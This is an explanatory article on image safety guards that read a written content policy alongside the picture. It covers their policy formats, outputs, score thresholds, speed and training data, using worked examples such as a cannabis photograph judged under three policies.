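# Image guard models that take a written safety policy as input

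## Why an image guard needs a written policy

An image guard is a model that decides whether a picture breaks a safety policy, a website's or company's written rules about what it forbids and allows. The guard's verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". Many guards also name the category of rule broken, such as violence or nudity, and some write a rationale, a short explanation of the verdict. Older guards take only the picture as input, and their developers fix the rules during training. Since 2024, researchers and companies have built guards that also take the text of the policy as input, so that an operator can change the rules by editing the text.

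Guards work at several points in the life of an image, the most familiar being the upload. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025 from Bluesky, a social network much smaller than Meta's or TikTok's. Human reviewers understand context well, but *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are expensive, they cannot keep up with such volumes, and the work can harm their mental health.

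Image generators need screening too, because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful picture. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate ten pictures from each of about 1,100 prompts designed to slip past filters on the user's text, and their guard marked 20% of the pictures as unsafe. It also marked as unsafe about 20,000 of the 1.3 million labeled photographs in ImageNet, a dataset long used to train vision models. A guard can take days to clean a dataset, but when it checks uploads, generated pictures or images sent to a chatbot, it has to answer while somebody waits. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, therefore report a guard's response time as well as its accuracy.

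### Classifiers with the rules built in

Before 2024, small classifiers did most of this work. A typical one uses an image encoder, often a model called CLIP that learned from captioned pictures, to turn the image into a list of numbers summarizing its content. A second component then labels that list "safe" or "unsafe". Q16, a widely used example, compares the image's numbers with two reference points that its developers tuned in training, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones. NudeNet, a nudity detector of the kind practitioners call an NSFW ("not safe for work") filter, doesn't use CLIP. Its developers trained the whole network on labeled photographs. None of these classifiers lets an operator enter a rule.

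Image safety classifiers have uneven coverage. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five popular classifiers with a harm taxonomy, the list of categories into which a policy divides forbidden content. The taxonomy had 11 categories, taken from OpenAI's rules for its image generator DALL·E. Q16 covered all of them except sexual content and spam, while NudeNet covered only sexual content.

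### Measuring a guard

Suppose a guard's performance is measured on 100 pictures, of which 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. The guard flags 24 pictures as unsafe, but only 16 of them are.

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe: 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the guard catches: 16 out of 20, or 80%. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

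F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 88% here, since the guard also passed 72 safe pictures. But a guard that called every picture safe would score 80% without catching any unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of unsafe pictures judged correctly (80%) and the share of safe pictures judged correctly (90%). The guard in the example scores 85%, and one that calls every picture safe scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

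The difference matters because harmful posts are rare on real platforms. Majumdar's team labeled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe, so a system that flagged nothing would have been 97.3% accurate. Every post that Bluesky's own moderation system flagged was unsafe (a precision of 1.00), but the system missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts (a recall of 0.12), giving it an F1 of 0.22.

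An operator can often trade one kind of error for the other. *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a guard that outputs a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a picture counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more innocent ones. Moving the threshold changes how cautious the guard is but doesn't change the rules it applies.

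### Where fixed classifiers fall short

Helff and colleagues tested two NSFW filters and Q16 on pictures from nine categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, animal cruelty and weapons or drugs. The filters reached balanced accuracies of 50.4% and 51.2%, and Q16 reached 69.7%.

The first two figures understate how well the filters do their intended job. Their developers built them to catch only nudity and pornography, so they passed nearly everything else and scored poorly on a test with nine categories. On sexual images alone, Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.62 for NudeNet and 0.74 for another filter, NSFW_Detector. Q16's figure is probably too high, because its training data included some of the images in Helff's test set, which was partly drawn from the same photo collection.

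Running several classifiers together can widen their coverage. Researchers commonly pair Q16 with NudeNet and reject a picture if either one flags it. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for this pair over the categories it covers. They also found that the filter shipped with Stable Diffusion did worse on AI-generated sexual images (0.73) than on real photographs (0.83). More training data and more categories could plausibly improve all these scores.

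The harder problem is that operators disagree about which pictures are unsafe. ImageNet contains many pictures of rifles and tanks. Q16 flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet pictures as unsafe, and when Helff's team examined them, they found that it did not separate harmless depictions of weapons from illegal ones. Their own guard placed 36,000 pictures in its category for weapons and drugs but marked only 11,000 of them as violations, because the policy they gave it allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. Someone choosing pictures for a toddlers' book might reasonably want all 36,000 removed. Neither could make Q16 apply their standard by describing it. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that such a classifier must be retrained with new labels each time the definition of harm changes.

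### One photograph, three policies

The same photograph of an adult smoking cannabis might appear above a news site's article on drug law, in an upload to a children's app, or on a product page of an online shop that sells cannabis in a country where this is legal. The news site, the app and the shop each have their own policy.

| Where the photograph would appear | The rule that decides | Correct verdict |
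|---|---|---|
| News site | Pictures may show drug use as part of reporting, but not advertise drugs | Safe |
| Children's app | No cannabis, tobacco, alcohol or hard drugs | Unsafe |
| Shop in a country where cannabis is legal | Pictures may show the products, but not people consuming them | Unsafe |

The news site's rule is made up for this example. The other two rules follow policies that Song and colleagues wrote to test guards. One policy is for children's channels and health apps, and the other is for online pharmacies and health stores.

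The shop's policy forbids showing people smoking, so the photograph is unsafe there even though the country allows cannabis and the shop sells it. A picture of the same cannabis in a jar would pass at the shop but still fail on the children's app, so the two "unsafe" verdicts in the table have different grounds. The country's law isn't enough to determine the verdict. Song's team also wrote a general policy for places such as Canada, Thailand and California that blocks only hard drugs, and the photograph is safe under it. A guard would therefore be wrong for the news site if it had learned that cannabis is unsafe, and wrong for the shop if it had learned that cannabis is fine where it is legal.

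A fixed classifier computes a verdict *f*(*x*) from an image *x*. The three operators need *f*(*x*, *P*), where *P* is the policy in force. Song and colleagues describe acceptability as a relation between an image and a policy. A policy flip is a case where the same image has opposite correct verdicts under two policies, as the photograph does for the news site and the children's app. Policy flips are the natural test of whether a guard uses the policy at all, because the image is identical and so cannot explain a change of verdict.

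How many images change label between two policies depends on how far apart the policies are. Piao and colleagues had people label one set of images under five policies, ranging from extremely permissive to extremely restrictive. The share labeled unsafe was 0% under the most permissive policy and 59% under the most restrictive, which counted even a picture of a couple embracing as a violation. The results show that labels for the same images can change greatly with the policy. But the team made both extremes counterintuitive on purpose, so the results are a poor guide to how often two ordinary platforms would disagree.

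Real policies are also too detailed to reduce to a list of category names. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Most of Meta's policy is details on how to apply the rules, and a label such as "violence" leaves those details out.

### How a model takes in a picture and a policy

The newer guards are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. In the common design, the encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Another component converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives one sequence containing the picture's vectors and the words of the prompt, and it relates each part of the sequence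 to the parts before it. For a guard, the prompt contains the policy and a question, such as whether the image violates it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because the policy is part of the input, like the picture, replacing the children's app's rules with the shop's requires no change to the model.

A large general-purpose VLM can do this job without special training, but it is expensive to run at scale. Majumdar's team paid between $17 and $63 to run a leading commercial model once over 4,000 posts, or roughly half a cent to one and a half cents per post. At that rate, screening the 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky would have cost about $5 million to $18 million. Most guard developers instead take a small open VLM, with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and train it for this one task.

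Developers have to train a guard to follow a written policy, because putting the policy in the prompt does not ensure that it affects the verdict. Helff and colleagues gave Llava, the general-purpose model on which they built their guard, several unsafe pictures together with a policy that permitted what the pictures showed. Llava described the pictures competently but mostly did not change its rating. These few examples illustrate the failure that training has to correct, but they don't measure how common it is.

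Two kinds of training are common in this field. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model examples that include the desired output and adjust its parameters to make that output more likely. An example might be the cannabis photograph, the children's app's policy and the answer "unsafe: drugs". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and developers reward the correct ones, which makes whatever led to those answers more likely. For the same photograph, an answer ending in "unsafe" would earn the reward under the children's app's policy but not under the news site's, whatever explanation came before it.

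### The main models

The guards below all take an image and a written policy. The dates are those of first publication.

- LlavaGuard, June 2024. Helff and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, trained it on a nine-category policy that users can edit.
- ShieldGemma 2, April 2025. Google's guard answers yes or no to one policy at a time.
- SafeVision, October 2025. Xu and colleagues gave it a fast mode that returns only a label and a slower one that adds an explanation.
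- SafeGuard-VL, March 2026. Piao and colleagues, at Fudan University, Tencent and Peking University, first taught it to describe unsafe images and then used RL to teach it to judge them under a policy.
- SingGuard, June 2026. In *SingGuard* (2026), a team at Ant Group presents a family of guards that check pictures, users' questions and chatbots' answers against the policy rule by rule.
- PolicyShiftGuard, July 2026. Song and colleagues trained it on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same picture.
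- Shieldstral, July 2026. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) takes the policy as a question in plain language and returns a yes or no.
- Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, August 2026. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present NVIDIA's guard for text and images in 12 languages, which accepts a custom policy.

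## How the policy is written and how the verdict comes out

### One call to a guard

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of an adult smoking cannabis to a site that runs LlavaGuard with its standard policy. The site's software sends the guard the picture and a long prompt. The prompt opens with a request for a safety assessment, followed by the policy, which has nine categories numbered O1 to O9, from hate and harassment to disasters and emergencies. It then lists three steps for the guard: choose a rating, choose a category and explain the reason. It ends with a template for the answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can easily read.

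The guard then fills in the template. For this photograph the answer might be:

```
{
  "rating": "Unsafe",
  "image-category": "O6: Weapons or Substance Abuse",
  "rationale": "The image shows a person smoking cannabis.
                The policy does not allow content that promotes its use."
}
```

The site's software reads the rating and might then block the upload or put it in a queue for a human moderator. Helff and colleagues define "Unsafe" as meaning that a picture needs further examination, which suggests sending it to the queue. The software also needs a way to handle answers it cannot read, such as one with no rating. *SingGuard* counted every unreadable answer as an error in its tests, but a live site would do better to send the picture to a person.

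LlavaGuard's policy is ambiguous about this photograph. Category O6 forbids pictures of people using illegal drugs, and pictures that promote tobacco, alcohol or cannabis. Where cannabis is legal, only the second rule can apply, and the verdict depends on whether a picture of someone smoking promotes smoking. The policy doesn't define "promote", but in an example training rationale from Helff's team, a picture of someone drinking alcohol counts as promoting it, so the guard has probably learned the strict reading. An operator who prefers the lenient reading has to write it into the policy.

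### Four policy formats

LlavaGuard's policy gives each category two lists, headed "Should not" and "Can". The nudity category, for example, forbids visible genitalia but allows educational pictures of the human body. Helff and colleagues argue that without the list of permitted content, a guard might ban all nudity, including pictures that doctors and teachers need. Pictures that fit none of the nine categories get a tenth label, "NA", and always count as safe.

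ShieldGemma 2 takes one policy per call. Its input is the image, followed by an instruction to follow the exact wording of the policy, the policy itself in a sentence or two, and a question asking whether the image violates it. Google supplies three policies, on sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. None clearly covers the cannabis photograph, since the dangerous content policy is about things like building firearms, promoting terrorism or giving instructions for suicide. A site that wants to screen for cannabis must write its own policy, and *ShieldGemma 2* lists as a limitation that Google did not specifically train the guard for policies outside its three areas.

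PolicyShiftGuard takes a bundle of seven policies in one call, one for each of these categories:

- nudity and sexual content
- violence, hate and self-harm
- drugs and other regulated goods
- copyright and brands
- cultural and religious sensitivities
- privacy
- text that appears in the picture

Song and colleagues wrote several policies for each category. Each policy names the kind of platform it is for, states a guiding principle, and lists what it blocks and allows. An operator can combine a strict policy on nudity with a lenient one on drugs.

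Any of the seven policies can block a picture, even if the others allow it. For example, a bundle might have a drug policy that allows cannabis and a privacy policy, written for a street-map service, that blocks recognizable faces. Under this bundle, the photograph of the smoker is unsafe if the smoker's face is recognizable, even though the drug policy allows it.

SingGuard takes a list of rules of any length. A rule can be just a category name or a detailed paragraph with its own scope and exceptions. The default list covers more than 80 specific risks, but an operator's list replaces it, and the prompt instructions limit the guard to judging against the rules in that list. A picture of an illegal weapons sale is therefore safe under a list that covers only gambling. This gives the operator a lot of control, but the guard should not enforce a rule the operator forgot to include.

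The verdict depends more on the policy's wording when the format is freer. One example in *SingGuard* pairs a photograph of a rhinoceros near water with a list that includes a rule titled "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments". In its reasoning, the guard matches the rule to the scene, but its verdict is "safe" because nothing in the policy makes an ordinary wildlife photograph unsafe. That is a sensible reading, but it would be the wrong result for an operator who had listed the title in order to ban such pictures. LlavaGuard's "Should not" heading removes this ambiguity, as does the phrase "shall not" in Google's policies.

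Longer policies also give a guard more chances to raise false alarms, whatever their format. Suppose a guard checks each rule separately, and each check wrongly flags 2% of safe pictures. If the errors were independent, seven rules would block 13% of safe pictures, and 30 rules would block 45%. The true figures would be lower because the same confusing picture can trip several rules, but adding a rule would probably still block some more safe pictures.

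### Four kinds of change

The table shows four ways an operator could rewrite the children's app's rule on drugs, ordered roughly from the easiest for a guard to follow to the hardest. It also gives the correct verdicts for the photograph of the smoker, whose face is recognizable, and for pictures of cannabis in a jar and a mountain lake.

| Change | Policy after the change | Smoker | Jar | Lake |
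|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cannabis, tobacco, alcohol or hard drugs | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Exempt a category | The drugs category does not apply, and any picture of drugs is allowed | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Redraw a boundary | Pictures may show cannabis, tobacco and alcohol, but not people consuming them; no hard drugs | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Add a category | Any picture of drugs is allowed; no recognizable faces | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
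| Contradict common sense | Only pictures of identity documents or bank cards are allowed | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

**Exempting a category.** The guard only has to recognize that a picture belongs to the category and let it pass. In LlavaGuard's format, the operator replaces the category's two lists with a statement that the category is "non-violating" and any such content is allowed. With ShieldGemma 2, the operator stops making the call that checks for drugs. Skipping the call is more reliable than a written exemption because the guard has no exemption to interpret, but the guard could still flag a drug-related photograph when checking for dangerous content.

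LlavaGuard's operator can redraw a category's boundary by moving an item from "Should not" to "Can", or the other way round. The guard then has to tell apart pictures within one category, sometimes by a small detail such as a lit joint. Song and colleagues drew some unusual boundaries. Their policy for schools forbids toy guns, lightsabers and magic wands along with real weapons. Their policy for news archives allows real bloodshed in news photographs but forbids fictional bloodshed from games and films.

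Some boundaries depend on facts that are not in the picture. The news site in the running example allows pictures of drug use as part of reporting, but the guard receives only the photograph and the policy, not the article. The guard can't reliably apply this exception unless the operator adds a sentence explaining that the picture illustrates a news story.

Adding a category requires the guard to look for something its training may never have treated as relevant, such as a face or a license plate. SingGuard needs one more rule in its list, and ShieldGemma 2 needs one more call. LlavaGuard's answer template lists the permitted category names, so the operator has to add the new name to both the template and the policy. PolicyShiftGuard is the least flexible, because its training bundles always had the same seven categories. An operator can swap in a new policy for any of those seven, but an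 eighth category would be a kind of input that was not in its training.

**Contradicting common sense.** Song's team wrote the last policy in the table for a bank's identity check, where customers should upload only a document. The lake is harmless but doesn't belong in that form, so it counts as "unsafe", which here only means "not allowed". To get this right, a guard has to set aside most of what it has learned about which pictures are harmful. The team's policy for a museum archive, which forbids swimwear but allows nudes in classical paintings, is a milder case.

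The order of difficulty is only approximate. Applying a new category with an obvious visual sign, such as faces, may well be easier for a guard than distinguishing reporting on drugs from advertising them.

### What the guard returns

All four guards can say that the photograph of the smoker breaks the children's app's policy, but they return different amounts of information.

LlavaGuard outputs JSON with a rating, a category and a rationale. The rating comes first, so software that needs only the rating can stop generation there. LlavaGuard also assigns a category to safe pictures that touch on a sensitive subject. For example, it can rate a picture of a soldier with a rifle at a checkpoint "Safe" and still put it in the weapons category.

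ShieldGemma 2 answers "Yes" if the picture violates the policy and "No" if it doesn't. The operator asks about each policy separately, so a picture that breaks several rules can get a "Yes" for each, whereas LlavaGuard names only the category that fits best. Google also trained ShieldGemma 2 to give a short rationale, but the standard prompt asks only for "Yes" or "No".

PolicyShiftGuard would output "true | 03". "True" means that the picture violates the bundle, and 03 is the number for regulated goods. If the picture passed, the output would be just "false". Song and colleagues report that the output is usually no more than five tokens long, and the first token is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether to block. If a picture violates several policies, PolicyShiftGuard identifies one of them.

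SingGuard has three modes. In fast mode, it writes "safe" or "unsafe" and then the title of the broken rule, as the operator worded it. A site could use that title to tell the user which rule the upload broke. In slow mode, it writes "safe" or "unsafe", goes through the rules one by one, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. In hybrid mode, it also starts with "safe" or "unsafe" but continues to the reasoning only if its confidence in that word is low.

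### Turning the answer into a score

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next and usually writes the most likely one. A guard that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.51 would write the same answer as one that gave it 0.99. The difference is useful to an operator, but the software has to read the probabilities to detect it.

*ShieldGemma 2* gives a formula that turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

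score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*)

LL is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the token's probability. *T* (the temperature) and *α* are constants that the developer or operator chooses. When *T* is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and returns the probability.

Suppose the guard assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" for the photograph of the smoker. The remaining 0.1 is spread over other tokens and isn't used in the formula. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. With *α* = 0.1, it is (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.64.

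The temperature *T* controls how far scores spread from the middle. With *α* = 0, the score falls to 0.59 at *T* = 2 and rises to 0.80 at *T* = 0.5. Changing the temperature does not change the order in which the pictures rank.

The constant *α* pulls every score toward 0.5, most strongly when both answers have low probabilities. If "Yes" had a probability of only 0.02 and "No" 0.01, the score without *α* would again be 0.67, which would suggest a fairly clear answer. With *α* = 0.1 it drops to 0.52, which is more sensible because the guard would almost certainly have written something other than "Yes" or "No".

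### Moving the threshold

To see what moving the threshold does to precision and recall, take the earlier example of 100 pictures, 20 of them unsafe, and suppose that the guard flagged 24 of them at a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Pictures flagged | Really unsafe | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 19 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 16 | 67% | 80% |
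| 0.8 | 11 | 10 | 91% | 50% |

A children's app might choose a threshold of 0.3 and accept that half of the pictures it blocks are innocent. A site that sends flagged pictures to a small team of moderators might choose 0.8. The app would block the photograph of the smoker, which scored 0.67, but the site would not flag it.

A guard that only writes text gives the operator a single row of this table. In Google's tests on pictures of violence, judged by Google's policy, LlavaGuard's 7-billion-parameter version caught every violation, but only 40% of the pictures it flagged were violations. ShieldGemma 2, with a tuned threshold, caught 90% of violations, and 80% of the pictures it flagged were violations. The comparison was not neutral, since Google wrote the policy, generated the test pictures and had trained its own guard on similar ones. But it shows the problem with a guard that only writes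 text and raises too many false alarms. The operator has no threshold to raise and can only reword the policy, which may not help.

Reading the token probabilities solves this problem. LlavaGuard's parameters are public, so an operator who runs it can compare the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" when the guard writes its rating. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that different uses call for different thresholds but leave the question to future work. With a commercial model that runs on its owner's servers, the operator depends on the owner to provide the probabilities.

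A threshold lets the operator choose which errors to make, but it does little for overall accuracy. When Google's team used ShieldGemma 2's written "Yes" or "No" instead of the best threshold, F1 fell by only 0.8%.

A score of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of pictures with that score are violations, so the operator has to choose a threshold by testing several on labeled pictures. A threshold that works for one policy may not work for another. Even with thresholds that Google's team had tuned, ShieldGemma 2's precision ranged from 80% on violence to 96% on dangerous content. If the operator then edits the policy, some of the labels will be wrong and the threshold may be too, so checking it requires a new set of labels.

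SingGuard's hybrid mode uses a similar score to decide whether to check further. It divides the probability of the word the guard chose by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe", which is ShieldGemma 2's formula with *T* = 1 and *α* = 0. If this confidence reaches a set threshold, the guard stops. Otherwise, it checks the rules one by one. For example, a guard that gave "unsafe" 0.6 and "safe" 0.3 would have a confidence of 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.9 it would continue. Raising the threshold makes checking more careful but slower. *SingGuard* cautions that these confidence figures may be unreliable for content unlike the training data, where careful checking matters most.

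### Speed and cost

Most of the difference in speed between guards of similar size comes from how much text they generate. The table gives the reported times per picture. The A100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Guard | Answer | Seconds per picture | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | JSON | 0.075 | One A100 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | Verdict and category | 0.13 | One A100 |
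| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | Yes or No | 0.13 | One A100 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | Verdict and category | 0.16 | One A100 |
| SingGuard, fast | Verdict and rule | 0.43 | Not stated |
| SingGuard, hybrid | Verdict, with reasoning if unsure | 0.67 | Not stated |
| SingGuard, slow | Verdict, reasoning and rule | 7.28 | Not stated |

Helff and colleagues measured LlavaGuard's time, and Song and colleagues measured the times for PolicyShiftGuard and ShieldGemma 2. SingGuard's times come from its own developers and may reflect different hardware, so they are best compared only with one another. SingGuard's slow mode takes 17 times as long as its fast mode. Song and colleagues found a similar ratio on their own machines when they compared two guards with 7 billion parameters each. GuardReasoner-VL, which writes out its reasoning, took 3.3 seconds per picture, 20 times as long as PolicyShiftGuard.

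A guard that gives short answers needs only modest hardware to screen a large site. At 0.16 seconds per picture, one A100 can screen about 530,000 pictures a day. The 1.14 billion Bluesky posts that Majumdar's team collected over ten months average about 3.7 million a day. If every post had one picture, seven A100s running PolicyShiftGuard could keep up on average, though not at busy times. GuardReasoner-VL would need more than 140 A100s.

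#### One call or many

The number of calls also affects the total time. PolicyShiftGuard covers seven categories in a single call. ShieldGemma 2 needs seven calls for the same categories, which would take a little over 0.9 seconds if they ran one after another at 0.13 seconds each.

Much of that work is repetition, because all seven calls contain the same picture. *ShieldGemma 2* therefore recommends processing the picture once, caching the results, and reusing them for each policy. This works because the picture comes first in the prompt, so the model's calculations for it don't depend on the policy. If the policy came first, the software would have to reprocess the picture for each policy. But it could then cache the policy instead, which helps an operator who checks millions of pictures against one long policy.

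Checking every rule in a single call may be less accurate, though it looks more efficient. The SingGuard paper reports that its guard was more reliable when it checked one rule at a time, because unrelated rules in the same prompt interfered with the decision. The paper presents this as practical experience and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A method called Rule Isolation Mask gets most of the benefits of both approaches. It puts the picture first and all the rules after it in one long input, but lets the model relate each rule only to the picture and not to the other rules. The model also treats every rule as if it came directly after the picture, wherever it is in the input. The operator gets a separate verdict for each rule, as with separate calls, but the model processes the picture only once and checks all the rules at the same time. With 30 rules, this made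 the 2-billion-parameter SingGuard more than five times as fast as separate calls. The gain is larger when the picture and its accompanying text are long compared with the rules, because the method avoids more repeated work. It is smaller in the slow mode, where 30 long chains of reasoning would not fit in the chip's memory at once.

### A worked use: auditing ImageNet

Helff and colleagues used LlavaGuard's default policy to audit ImageNet. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per picture, so it can check all 1.3 million pictures on one A100 in about 27 hours.

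The guard assigned 105,000 pictures to one of the nine categories and rated 20,000 of them, or 1.5% of the dataset, as unsafe. The other 85,000 touched on a sensitive subject in a way that the policy allows.

Someone with a stricter policy can start from the longer of the two lists. For example, a publisher who wants to forbid all weapons can rerun the guard on only the 36,000 pictures in the weapons and drugs category, which takes 45 minutes. This only works for subjects the original policy covered. To find all recognizable faces, the publisher would have to search all 1.3 million pictures again.

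The audit also found pictures with problematic labels. One labeled "bath tub" mainly shows a naked person. A model trained on such examples could learn to associate bathtubs with nudity.

It is uncertain how many of the 20,000 flagged pictures really break the policy, since nobody has labeled all of ImageNet by this standard. Helff's team asked people to review a sample of the guard's assessments of ImageNet and several other collections, and they agreed with 88% of the safety ratings. But seeing the guard's answers may have influenced the reviewers. High overall agreement is also weak evidence that the guard flagged the right pictures, because flagged pictures are a tiny minority. If the guard wrongly flagged just 1% of the safe pictures in ImageNet, there would be about 13,000 false alarms, nearly two thirds of the 20,000. On the team's own test set, which has many more difficult cases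 than ImageNet, the figures for the larger version of the guard imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of safe pictures.

A plausible total also doesn't show that a guard found the right pictures. Llava, LlavaGuard's base model, flagged 23,000 ImageNet pictures under the same policy, close to LlavaGuard's 20,000, but it flagged only 22% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had. Roughly 4,400 pictures were flagged by both models, and more than 34,000 by only one.

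The 20,000 pictures are therefore best treated as a list for people to check. At ten seconds per picture, checking them would take about 56 hours, compared with about 3,600 hours for all of ImageNet.

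## Where the training images and labels come from

LlavaGuard's policy leaves "promote" undefined, and Google's policy on violence forbids "excessive" blood and gore without defining how much is excessive. A guard learns the missing definitions from its training examples, so its decisions depend on which images its developers collected and who labeled them. The table shows how the developers of four guards got their images and labels.

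| Guard | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Photographs and web images, 5,466 samples | People |
| ShieldGemma 2 | About 30,000 generated pictures and 120,000 web images | Gemini, a large Google model |
| SafeVision | About 525,000 web images | A classifier, checked by four VLMs |
| SafeGuard-VL, SFT stage | About 100,000 web images | Captions that one VLM wrote and another rewrote |

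### Photographs labeled by people

Helff and colleagues began with the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which psychologists assembled to study moral and emotional reactions. Most of its pictures on unsafe subjects show violence or hate. Almost none are sexual, and few show self-harm or animal cruelty, so the team searched Google and Bing until every category had at least 100 pictures of varying severity.

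People then gave each picture a category and one of four ratings: highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe or generally safe. The guard outputs only "Safe" or "Unsafe", but the finer ratings let the team look at clear and borderline cases separately.

Each of the 5,466 samples pairs a picture with a policy. In 3,242 of them the policy is LlavaGuard's default. In the rest, the team exempted some categories and worked out the new label from the old one, so the number of different pictures is probably closer to 3,242. (Helff and colleagues give the same figure for the number of safe samples, which may be a slip.)

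The dataset is small, and training the 7-billion-parameter version on it took less than four hours on five A100 chips. Balanced accuracy on held-out samples rose from 61% for the base model to 91% after training.

The labels may limit how much higher the score can go. The guard scored 94% on pictures that the annotators rated highly unsafe or generally safe, and 88% on borderline pictures. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels explain the missing 6% on the clear cases. That is plausible, but they don't report how often their annotators agreed.

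For UnsafeBench, two members of Qu and colleagues' team labeled each of 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third settled the disagreements. All three used the same written definitions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. Some of the disagreement must be about which pictures were too blurry or garbled to judge, but the figure still suggests that careful people with the same policy often reach different verdicts.

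LlavaGuard's annotators mostly labeled images under a single policy, which is a more serious limit for a guard that is supposed to follow any policy. If an annotator labels the photograph of the smoker "unsafe" and puts it in the weapons and drugs category, nobody can tell from the label whether the smoker's face is recognizable, or whether the picture shows someone consuming cannabis or only the product. The label therefore doesn't determine the verdict under a privacy policy or the cannabis shop's policy. Helff and colleagues acknowledge the problem and encourage others to collect labels under varying policies.

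### Generated pictures labeled by a model

Google's team wanted training pictures that covered each of its policies evenly, so it generated many of them. *ShieldGemma 2* describes the process in four steps:

1. The team writes down the policy, its exceptions and a few examples.
2. A generator program expands this into several trees. One tree divides the policy's subject into topics and subtopics. Others list contexts, parts of the world, groups of people and artistic styles.
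3. The program combines end points from the different trees and turns each combination into a prompt. For example, it might combine terrorism, weapons, social media, Africa and pointillism into a request for a pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a market in Marrakech.
4. Imagen, Google's image generator, produces the picture.

The team inspected the results, adjusted the trees and examples, and ran the process again, ending up with about 10,000 pictures per policy.

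The trees give the developers far more combinations than they need. Five trees with 20 end points each would allow 3.2 million. Mixing styles with topics also removes a misleading clue. If every training image of terrorism were a news photograph, a guard could learn to associate that style with terrorism. This is less likely if the training data also includes watercolors of terrorism and news photographs of harmless markets.

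For real images, Google's team took a random sample from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. The team ran a text safety classifier on the captions and kept each image whose caption had more than a 10% probability of violating at least one policy. It then drew 120,000 training images at random from those. The low threshold lets in many harmless pictures with suspicious captions, which help the guard learn what not to flag. But the filter would exclude most violent pictures with bland captions.

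To label each picture, the team gave it to Gemini 2 Flash with the policy and a few worked examples, and had the model break the decision into smaller questions before answering. They didn't use the prompt or caption as the label because Imagen may draw something milder than the prompt describes, and captions are often wrong. Using Gemini requires very little human labeling, and developers only have to write a new prompt to start on a new policy. *ShieldGemma 2* reports no accuracy figure for Gemini's labels.

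#### Borderline examples

Random combinations mostly produce pictures that are easy to classify, so Google's team also looked for hard ones. It generated image prompts that ShieldGemma 1, Google's earlier text guard, wrongly flagged or wrongly allowed, as judged by a much larger Gemini-based model. It then made pictures from those prompts and added them to the training data. The method assumes that a prompt that is borderline for a text guard will produce a picture that is borderline for an image guard.

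To test the method, the team trained a second guard without these borderline examples. The table gives the results, in percent, on Google's own test set.

| Policy | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 85.9 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Danger | 91.8 | 95.6 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 93.7 |
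| Violence | 76.1 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 85.0 |

The borderline examples raised F1 by 2.4 points for danger and 2.7 for violence, mostly by improving precision. Google's team gives the difference for danger as 2.6% in the running text. The test set has about 500 pictures per policy, and 67% of the danger pictures and 32% of the violence pictures violate the policy they are tested against. The gain therefore works out to a drop in false alarms from about 27 to 14 for danger and from about 45 to 36 for violence, while the guard caught only a few more violations.

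These differences between two training runs amount to about ten pictures, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Sexual content showed no overall benefit, because the guard raised fewer false alarms but also missed more violations.

### Pictures that several models agree on

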